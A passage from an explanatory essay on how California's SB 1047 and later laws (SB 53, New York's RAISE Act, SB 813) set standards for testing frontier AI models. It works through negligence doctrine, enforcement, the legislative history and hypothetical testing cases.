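For a careless company, such as the one whose only test was a chemistry quiz, the change in enforcement was much more important than the change in wording. Suppose the company's model had hurt nobody and posed no imminent threat. Under the new wording alone, the state could still have fined the company, because a quiz falls short of both reasonable assurance and reasonable care. The change in penalties alone would have removed the threat of a fine and left an injunction as the main legal risk.

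Suppose the developer with the volunteer trial designed it well, got an unclear result and released the model with safeguards. With the new penalties but the old wording, it would have avoided a fine as long as nothing went wrong, but would still have breached the testing clause if its other evidence was no better. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction over the breach, and an auditor would have had to report it. With the new wording but the old penalties, the developer would probably have complied with the clause, so the state could have fined it only if it had broken another rule, such as the release ban.

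The difference would have been greater if someone had used that model to hurt people. The new limits on penalties would no longer have protected the developer, because the harm could have exposed it to fines and damages. Under the old wording, the state could have argued that the developer released the model even though its tests never provided the required assurance. The new wording would have let the developer defend itself by showing that it tested as carefully as a reasonable company would.

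The sums involved also make the enforcement change look smaller. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million. The amended bill still allowed injunctions, and one that kept the model off the market could easily have cost the developer more, though courts would not have granted it lightly.

The enforcement change therefore did more than the wording change to reduce the state's power over companies that tested badly. The wording change probably mattered more to companies that intended to test seriously, because it determined whether an honest but inconclusive result put them in breach of the law.

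## How a court would have judged reasonable care

California required ordinary care of everyone long before Wiener put "reasonable care" into SB 1047. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, existing law, in section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought those injuries on themselves.

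This is the basic rule of negligence, the part of tort law that deals with carelessness. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* contrasts negligence with liability without fault, under which a defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A person who sues for negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a powerful AI system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have built the worm without the system.

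Duty is the obligation to take care. People generally owe it to anyone they foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, but judges can exempt whole categories of cases. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. Courts have also protected gun makers from some claims over foreseeable misuse, and could protect AI developers in the same way. But AI companies have themselves warned that criminals may misuse their models, so they would struggle to call the worm unforeseeable.

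Breach is the failure to take care, and the jury usually decides whether it happened. Under California's standard jury instruction, a person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. In the worm case, the jury would consider whether a reasonably careful developer would have tested for this kind of misuse.

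To prove causation, the victim has to show that the worm would not have done the damage if the company had been careful, and that the criminal's act was foreseeable enough for the company to share the blame.

Damage means a kind of loss that the law compensates. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law covers purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. A shop that loses a week's sales in a blackout may therefore have no claim, even if the attackers who caused the blackout used a carelessly released model.

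### The price of a precaution

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals case. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while her attendant was ashore, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Omitting a precaution is careless if:

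*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, *P* is the size of the reduction. Suppose a $5 million test campaign would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by two percentage points. It would save 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million in expectation, which is more than it costs, so omitting it is careless. If it would cut the chance by only half a percentage point, it would save $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, and omitting it is not careless.

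Nobody can directly observe a difference of one or two percentage points in risk, so expert witnesses would have to calculate it from other estimates. They might put the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw at 10 percent, the chance that an undiscovered flaw leads to the harm at 50 percent, and the chance that the tests find the flaw in time to fix it at 40 percent. Multiplying the three gives a difference of two percentage points. If the tests would find the flaw only 10 percent of the time, the difference falls to half a point.

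So reasonable care can require less testing when the tests are poor. The immaturity of the science, which SB 1047's critics stressed all summer, would have helped a developer defend its decision to skip an expensive test, but much less so if the possible harm was mass death. If a court put the loss at 10,000 lives and valued each at $10 million, the same $5 million campaign would be worth running even if it reduced the probability of that loss by only 1 in 20,000. But estimates of such small probabilities are mostly guesswork, and the experts hired by each side would disagree about them.

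Legal scholars disagree about what happens when no good test exists. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) called the bill's rules reasonable but also wanted developers to be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness). In later work that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law "has no purchase" on dangerous behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there was no reasonable precaution to take.

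Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He seems right that a jury would not be impressed by a developer who said it released a dangerous model because it had no way to make it safe. He also argues that courts can consider a model's public benefits, such as better medical diagnoses, under negligence law but not under strict liability.

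*Carroll Towing* was a shipping case and doesn't bind California's state courts, and the state's standard jury instruction contains no formula. Lawyers would still have used the case's comparison between the burden of a precaution and the expected harm to argue about whether a test was worth its cost.

### When the whole industry is careless

A developer accused of testing too little would probably point out that its rivals tested no more. Hand had rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that the courts must ultimately decide what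 care requires.

Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. Departing from custom hurts a developer more than following it helps, because courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If every other developer tests its model with the refusals removed, a developer that doesn't would struggle to show reasonable care. If no developer runs the test, it has a better argument but may still lose if the test was cheap and well known, as radio sets were by 1928.

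Early lawsuits over chatbots show such arguments in practice. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, they alleged that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch its model a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including with state-of-the-art tests related to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. In the cases Ramakrishnan found about a model's dangerous behaviour, the developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that it couldn't have predicted or prevented the behaviour.

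### The four factors

SB 1047 would have given courts more guidance than the ordinary jury instruction does. The enrolled text from the California Legislature listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
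4. the quality and rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

A protocol's quality and the developer's faithfulness to it can support different conclusions about whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose one company promises 2,000 hours of expert testing and completes 1,500, while another promises 500 and completes them all. A sensible court would give the first company credit for the extra thousand hours, because no single factor was conclusive. Even so, the shortfall might lead the first company's lawyers to advise it to promise less next time.

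Comparison with other developers could have raised or lowered the level of testing over time. Suppose three companies had spent 2,000, 1,500 and 500 hours testing whether similar models could help someone make biological weapons. Because SB 1047 required developers to publish their protocols, the Attorney General could easily have shown that the third company was behind, and that company would probably have tried to catch up. A company that invented a better test would also have raised the standard for its rivals.

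But if the leading company cut its testing to 500 hours, the third company's protocol would become comparable to a rival's without any improvement. If all three tested for 500 hours, comparing their protocols would not show that any of them was careless. This could happen without any agreement between them, because in such a small industry one company's decision changes the average. The company with the most powerful model might also have no comparable developer to measure itself against.

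*The T.J. Hooper* and the fourth factor, which depends on the developer's own investigation, would have limited this decline. The comparison would probably have done more to bring careless companies up to the average than to improve the most careful ones.

Fathom explains that negligence rules generally govern harm from intangible services, while stricter product liability rules often apply to mass-produced physical goods. Future of Life Institute (2026) proposed a model state bill that would classify frontier models as products. Courts would then consider safety protocols and pre-deployment testing when deciding whether a model was defective, whereas under SB 1047's four factors they would have considered them when deciding whether its developer had taken reasonable care.

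### Whether the new duty was redundant

Supporters of SB 1047 pointed out that its reasonable care standard echoed existing law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). If developers already had to take reasonable care, requiring it by statute might seem pointless. According to another article on the legal website Lawfare, courts didn't need new legislation to allow negligence claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

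The August testing clause would have added little for someone suing after an injury. The July text went further than negligence law by requiring tests that gave reasonable assurance, and the amendment removed that requirement. Courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, but this doesn't help a victim much when the law only requires reasonable care, because proving the breach means proving carelessness. More definite rules, such as the duty to assess a model before release, would have been more useful to a victim.

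The rest of the bill was not redundant, as a comparison with ordinary negligence law shows.

| | Ordinary negligence law | Enrolled SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to guard against criminal misuse | A judge may decide there is none | Written into the law for covered models |
| Who sues | People who have suffered a loss | The Attorney General |
| Earliest enforcement | Usually after the damage | Before any damage, by injunction |
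| Test records | Generally the developer's choice | Required, in enough detail to replicate the tests |
| Outside audits | Not required | Required every year |
| Purely financial loss | Rarely compensated | Probably counted as damage |

A public enforcer mattered because people can't sue over an injury until it happens. The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, and it did not require harm or a threat of harm for either.

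The record-keeping rules addressed a weakness in negligence law. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, since a worrying test result might later help a victim prove negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that such a record can expose a company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant as well as compensate the victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, as one solution, that legislatures require companies to investigate and document their risks. SB 1047 did this and also protected employees who told the state about a dangerous model or a breach of the rules.

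Complying with SB 1047 would not have given developers immunity. The bill's duties would have applied in addition to those under other laws, so a company could have complied with the bill and still lost a negligence case brought by a victim.

### Hindsight and expertise

Corporate Compliance Insights points out that courts often decide cases years after the events, by which time the technology and industry practice have changed. Suppose researchers discover a new way around a model's safeguards two months after its release. The jury should consider only what a careful developer could have known at the time, but jurors who know that a disaster followed may find this difficult.

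SB 1047's records would have helped a court judge reasonable care, because it could have checked the dated protocols and test results to see what a company knew and when. They would also have hurt a company that saw a warning sign and ignored it, but that is no reason to object to them.

A second objection is that courts lack the expertise to judge AI tests. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical knowledge could make decisions that shape AI development in unintended ways. Justice Speakers Institute's *AI Tort Liability* argues, however, that principles US courts have used for more than a century can handle harm caused by AI.

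The principles may be adequate, but courts also need reliable technical evidence, which normally comes from expert witnesses and industry standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that these sources may work less well for frontier AI, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. SB 1047 would have provided some independent evidence through outside audits and state guidance. But no expert agency would have decided whether a developer had tested enough, so a jury might still have had to choose between two experts whose claims it couldn't properly assess.

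### Whether the missing test would have helped

Victims may struggle to connect their losses to a particular AI model. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable to those models, as far as reasonably possible. This would have been hardest for published models, which anyone could copy and change.

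A victim who argues that the developer should have run a test also has to show that the test would probably have prevented the harm. The $5 million testing campaign in the earlier example was worth running because it would have saved $10 million in expectation. But it had only a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw in time, so the harm would probably have happened anyway. A court that applied the usual rule strictly would reject the claim, even though the developer was careless.

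The Attorney General would have faced the same difficulty in seeking a fine for past harm, because the violation had to have caused that harm. An injunction ordering the developer to run the tests would not have raised this problem.

Ramakrishnan proposes instead to make it easier for victims to prove carelessness. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. The victim would still have to prove causation.

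### Damage beyond a developer's means

A court can't make a company pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that once the possible damages exceed a company's resources, the threat of paying them gives it no financial reason to guard against even larger harms.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a company that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without precautions, the chance of the catastrophe is 2 percent. The first three columns of figures below come from his example or follow from it. The last column shows the total the company could expect to pay for precautions and damages if it were strictly liable and lost all its assets in a catastrophe.

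| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for the public, but under strict liability the basic ones are cheapest for the company. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a better incentive, because a company that takes enough care owes no damages. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the company would pay only the $50 million they cost, less than the $60 million it could expect to pay with the basic ones.

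The argument works less well for the comprehensive measures. A court that followed *Carroll Towing* should require them, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. The company could then either spend $200 million on them or use the basic measures at an expected cost of $60 million. If it cared only about money, it would choose the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care matches the reductions in risk. Real companies also care about their reputations, and their executives may not want to cause a catastrophe.

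SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem. A court could have held related companies liable together if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have blocked recovery. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability for violations to its customers. But these rules would not have helped if the whole corporate group had too little money to pay, and the bill did not require developers to carry insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss compulsory insurance as a partial solution, but note that insurers usually cap payouts and may be unable to insure such uncertain risks at all.

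The problem is a strong argument for enforcement before any harm occurs. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that liability after the event is not enough by itself, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' precautions in advance. Wiener restricted fines in August, which made enforcement before harm depend more on injunctions and audits.

### One developer under the three wordings

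Suppose a developer tries 3,000 times to get its model to help with a nerve agent, and every attempt fails. This is good evidence that such attacks rarely work on the version it tested. But the developer never tests a copy fine-tuned to remove the refusals. Whether its testing was good enough depends on the wording of the bill and on whether the developer publishes the model's weights.

| Wording | No fine-tuned copy tested, weights published | No fine-tuned copy tested, weights private | One fine-tuned copy tested, weights published |
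|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably exclude" | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| "Reasonable assurance" | Fails | May pass with other evidence | Uncertain |
| "Reasonable care" | Almost certainly fails | Uncertain | Probably passes |

Under the February wording, the developer would have failed even if it had kept the weights private. The definition of a hazardous capability included abilities that experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The developer had no evidence about those abilities, so it could not have claimed the limited duty exemption. Its best defence would have been separate evidence that the model contained too little knowledge of chemistry to be dangerous in any form.

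The July wording applied to the risk from the model and its derivatives, so access to the weights matters more. If the developer publishes the weights, its 3,000 results give no assurance about the altered copies that people will make. If it keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, evidence of strong security might provide some of the missing assurance.

Under the August wording, a court would consider whether a careful developer would have run the missing test. Suppose fine-tuning a copy and repeating the attempts would cost $500,000. The test is worth running if it lowers the risk of a $500 million harm by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the model is published, anyone can cheaply remove its refusals, so skipping the test would almost certainly be careless. If the weights are private, the main danger is theft, and a careful developer might spend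 the money on security instead. In either case, a developer whose protocol ignored fine-tuning would have broken the separate rule on post-training modifications.

Now suppose the developer does test one fine-tuned copy, using the most common method of removing refusals, and again gets no successes. It publishes the weights, and an attacker later makes the model useful by training it on specialist chemistry papers. Under the February wording, the developer would probably have failed because it left a plausible route to danger untested. Under the July wording, the result would depend on how much confidence the court thought testing one altered copy could give. Under the August wording, the developer would probably have met the testing clause if other careful companies tested the same way and nobody had yet shown that the attacker's method worked. Its case would be much weaker if training on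 chemistry papers was a well-known method and cheap to test.

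## Passage, veto and the laws that followed

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote letters about the amended SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, though the company was not certain. OpenAI told Wiener that it still opposed the bill.

Anthropic liked how the amended bill used reasonable care. If someone misused a model, its developer might share responsibility, and the developer's liability would depend partly on the quality of its safety and security protocol. Anthropic thought this would encourage companies to work out how to test for catastrophic risks. In July it had argued for limiting enforcement because the science of such testing was immature. Now it also saw this as a reason to pass the bill, because companies that expected a court to examine their protocols would have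 to invest in better ones.

Anthropic's main worry about "reasonable care" was that people other than judges would apply it. The bill required auditors to check compliance with all its provisions, so they would have had to decide whether a developer's testing was reasonable, as a jury would, before any accident had happened. The state's guidance to developers was optional, but the binding rules for auditors might have made that guidance compulsory in practice. Anthropic did not expect this, and thought good rules could give auditors well-defined standards. It also remained uneasy about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

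In OpenAI (2024), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that state laws would drive engineers and companies out of California. He suggested that states focus on issues like biased hiring software and deepfakes. He did not mention the standard of care or the difficulty of testing.

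Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter criticised no single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon did object to giving state agencies responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that objection would apply to any testing standard a state might adopt, so no change of wording could have satisfied OpenAI. Elon Musk joined Anthropic in cautiously supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

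### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to the California Legislature's record. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, when the tests still had to "reasonably exclude" danger.

More senators voted against the bill after Wiener softened it. His changes probably didn't cause the added opposition, since companies, trade groups and members of Congress had campaigned against the bill over the summer. But the changes didn't restore the near-unanimous support it had in the spring.

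Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. The Legislature never overrode the veto.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill without objecting to the standard of care. His message does not mention reasonable care, reasonable assurance, negligence or liability, and it does not discuss whether developers could have carried out the tests.

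Governor Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose which models to cover by the cost and amount of computing. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Some evidence supports this. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of a later bill. Designing a molecule is much easier than making it, but SB 1047 would not have required any tests of such a small system. However, this is an argument for a broader law, not for exempting the largest models.

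Newsom came closest to addressing the testing standard when he complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted the law to consider whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data. He was objecting to where the standards applied, and he could have made the same objection to any of the bill's three wordings.

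It is also poorly suited to the harms in the bill. A hospital's diagnostic software is riskier than a program that summarises emails, so a law about medical errors should treat them differently. But the same model may summarise one customer's emails and answer another customer's questions about pathogens, and its developer can't tell from the first use how dangerous the second might be.

Newsom also wrote that any solution had to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't explain the phrase, which presumably means measuring how quickly models are gaining abilities and writing rules to match. He raised this point about the bill as a whole and did not suggest that a different standard for the tests would have helped, though his comment could be read as a doubt about the science of testing, like Lofgren's.

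Newsom agreed with Wiener on much. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", that the consequences for bad actors must be enforceable, and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He was also willing to consider a California-only law if Congress did nothing.

In a statement, Senator Wiener complained that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and said that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was an exaggeration if ordinary negligence law counts as a restriction, because developers already had to take reasonable care not to injure people. The veto blocked the duties that the state could have enforced before an injury occurred.

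### The expert working group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that experts would help him develop new rules. According to Fortune (2024), the group was led by Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm American innovation. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

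The group published its final report in June 2025. The next month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had rewritten SB 1047, quoted the report at length in *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis of that bill. The quoted passages deal with what companies should disclose and who should check it, but do not propose a level of care or assurance that tests should reach.

The group compared AI companies with tobacco companies that had concealed their own findings about lung cancer. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the group wanted them to tell policymakers and outside experts what they had found. But it warned that disclosure has limits because developers don't fully understand the technology themselves, and it therefore called outside assessment "essential". It argued that independent evaluators would find problems that a company's own staff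 had missed.

The report also presented this approach as an alternative to relying on lawsuits. A company that published its safety measures and let others verify them could show that it followed best practices, and might therefore face less liability than it would under the uncertainty of "purely reactive litigation". Negligence law would still matter, but the state would not need to write a duty of care into a new statute.

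People who commented on a draft of the report pointed to the "lack of evaluation standards" and the shortage of qualified evaluators, a problem that had also affected SB 1047. A disclosure law can work despite this problem, because a company can describe an imperfect test accurately. But readers may still be unable to tell how good the test is.

### SB 53

Wiener turned some of these recommendations into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

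The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It put its main duties on developers that also had annual revenue above $500 million, so it focused even more narrowly on large companies than SB 1047 would have. Like SB 1047, it applied regardless of where a company deployed its model. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 therefore apply almost equally well to the bill he signed, except that a state department must now recommend updates to the definitions every year.

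This suggests that he cared more about what SB 1047 required of companies than his message implied. It does not show that he disliked "reasonable care" in particular. SB 53 also left out the release ban, the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the new state board, and any of these might have mattered more to him.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model.

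According to the committee's September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer has only to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages the risks. A court would probably expect some assessment, because the required topics include how the company applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments". Without that topic, a company might comply by publishing a framework that said it ran no tests. The list doesn't specify how good an assessment has to be.

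In August 2024, Wiener removed SB 1047's requirement to specify which test results would be sufficient. SB 53 brought back something close to it by requiring companies to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The committee's staff had asked for this in July 2025 so that outside experts could test a model against the same threshold and check the company's claims. The company still chooses the threshold and decides what to do when a model crosses it.

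### Care as an aim rather than a duty

The July draft of SB 53 mentioned care only in its findings, the opening statements in which legislators explain why they are passing a law. One finding said that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies developed it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". Another said that the bill was meant to increase transparency, but public safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

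A law's findings can help a court interpret it, but the Attorney General can't fine a company for ignoring them. The drafters evidently did not think that disclosure alone would make models safe, but they left further precautions to the companies' own judgment and to existing negligence law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wanted verification, and its staff compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. The committee added annual outside audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

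The auditors would have had a narrower job than under SB 1047. They would have checked whether the developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support conclusions about the developer's safety practices, but not whether the developer had taken reasonable care. This avoided the problem that Anthropic had raised with Newsom the year before, but an auditor could also have approved a company that faithfully carried out a weak test.

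By September the audits were gone, and Wiener had loosened several other rules that affected testing.

| Subject | Committee's text, July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the plan | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Published results | Results, the reasons for them and the limits of the assessments | Summaries of the assessments and results |
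| Whether outsiders could reproduce the tests | Developer must say how far they could | Not on the list of required topics |
| A model crosses a danger threshold for the first time | Report to the Attorney General | No such report |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Outside audits | Annual from 2030 | None |

The loss of the reproducibility and threshold rules matters because when a company reports that its model "did not cross the threshold" for biological weapons, a reader needs to know what the testers asked, how long they tried and whether they removed the model's refusals first. A summary may leave all of this out. SB 1047 would not have made these details public either, but it would have required developers to record them.

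### Keeping promises

A company can violate SB 53 even if it tests more than its rivals. In the earlier example, one company completed 1,500 of the 2,000 hours of testing it had promised, while another completed the 500 it had promised. SB 1047 would have let a court give the first company credit for the extra testing. Under SB 53, only the first company has failed to comply with its own framework.

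SB 53 gives companies even more reason than SB 1047 to promise less, though publication still exposes a weak plan to criticism. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, this rule lets a company lower a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old threshold, and explain the change a few weeks later. The summary it publishes at release might reveal this, but only if it is detailed enough.

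This narrower duty is simpler for the state to enforce. SB 1047's final text allowed fines for poor testing only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine whenever a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. Lawyers can compare the company's promises with its records instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done.

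SB 53's fines are small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of compute. The committee's staff called SB 53's penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

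SB 53 also closed a gap the working group had noticed. Until then, a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might have broken no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no whistleblower protection. The law makes the policy binding and protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation. It doesn't protect contractors, including many of the outside experts who test models.

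One part of SB 53 may still lead a court to examine the quality of a test. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company announces that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, and this turns out to be false. The company might defend itself by citing 3,000 failed attempts to get such help. The Attorney General could reply that no reasonable company would make so broad a claim without testing a copy of the model that had its refusals removed. The court would then have to judge the tests, but only because the company had made such a broad claim. A company that reported the 3,000 attempts and said what it had not tested would be much safer.

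SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also affects which results a company has to take seriously. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. SB 1047 excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. If a model repeats a dangerous method from one obscure virology paper, SB 53 may exclude the result, while SB 1047 might have counted it. If a model combines fragments from twenty papers into a usable method, the result is harder to exclude under either law.

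### Who supported the new approach

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was harsher than its description of SB 1047 in August 2024, when it described SB 1047's protocols as flexible policies "whose details are up to" the companies.

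SB 53 closely follows Anthropic's July 2024 proposal on enforcement before harm, but omits the proposal's other half, a rule on liability after a catastrophe. In its August letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic may have supported SB 53 because it judged an incomplete law better than none, and it told the committee that the bill was not perfect. It also argued that, without the law, competition might push companies to weaken their safety programmes.

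The trade groups' objections changed more. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wanted amendments, but the excerpts from their letter in the committee's analysis don't include the earlier claim that the bill demanded impossible certainty. That objection no longer applied, because SB 53 did not require tests to establish anything. The groups now raised concerns about fines for paperwork errors, the protection of trade secrets and the lack of a 60-day period to correct mistakes. They also argued that the revenue threshold wrongly excluded small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

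SB 53 partly met OpenAI's wish for national rules. It stopped California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. It also allowed the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules on catastrophic risk as an alternative to California's if they were at least as strict.

### New York and the release ban

New York's legislators initially kept more of SB 1047 than California's did. In June 2025, they passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

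This was essentially SB 1047's release ban, so careful testing would not by itself have been a defence. According to the September analysis of SB 53, the maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and companies had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which New York completed in 2026, replaced most of the original duties with ones modelled on SB 53 and removed the release ban. They kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

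With the ban gone, New York, like California, requires developers to publish a plan and keep to it, but no longer judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Newsom vetoed a bill and signed a weaker one a year later, while Hochul negotiated changes to New York's bill before signing it.

### Certification as evidence of care

Another California bill, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a different approach to the duty of care. Under the original version, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

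Under negligence law, a developer can't be sure its tests were careful enough until a jury has decided. Certification under SB 813 would have let a company find out before releasing its model. But the certifier could have been wrong, or could have asked for less to attract customers. A victim would then have had to overcome the certificate as well as prove that the developer was careless. The plan also depended on certifiers who knew what a good test looked like, whom California had struggled to find for SB 1047's audits.

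The table compares what these bills asked of a developer's tests.

| Bill | Main requirement | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled text | A testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Careful conduct for the tests, a result for the release |
| SB 53, text of September 2025 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Publication, and keeping to the developer's own plan |
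| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | A published protocol, and no deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publication for the plan, a result for the release |
| RAISE Act, as amended | A published framework modelled on California's | Publication, and keeping to the developer's own plan |
| SB 813, original text | Optional certification by an approved private body | A defence for certified developers in later lawsuits |

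## What model testing since 2025 shows about each standard

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no developer had to meet its testing clause. Since then, developers and outside testers have published detailed results for several leading models. These results allow an estimate of how well real tests would have met each of the three wordings.

### Dangers that developers could not rule out

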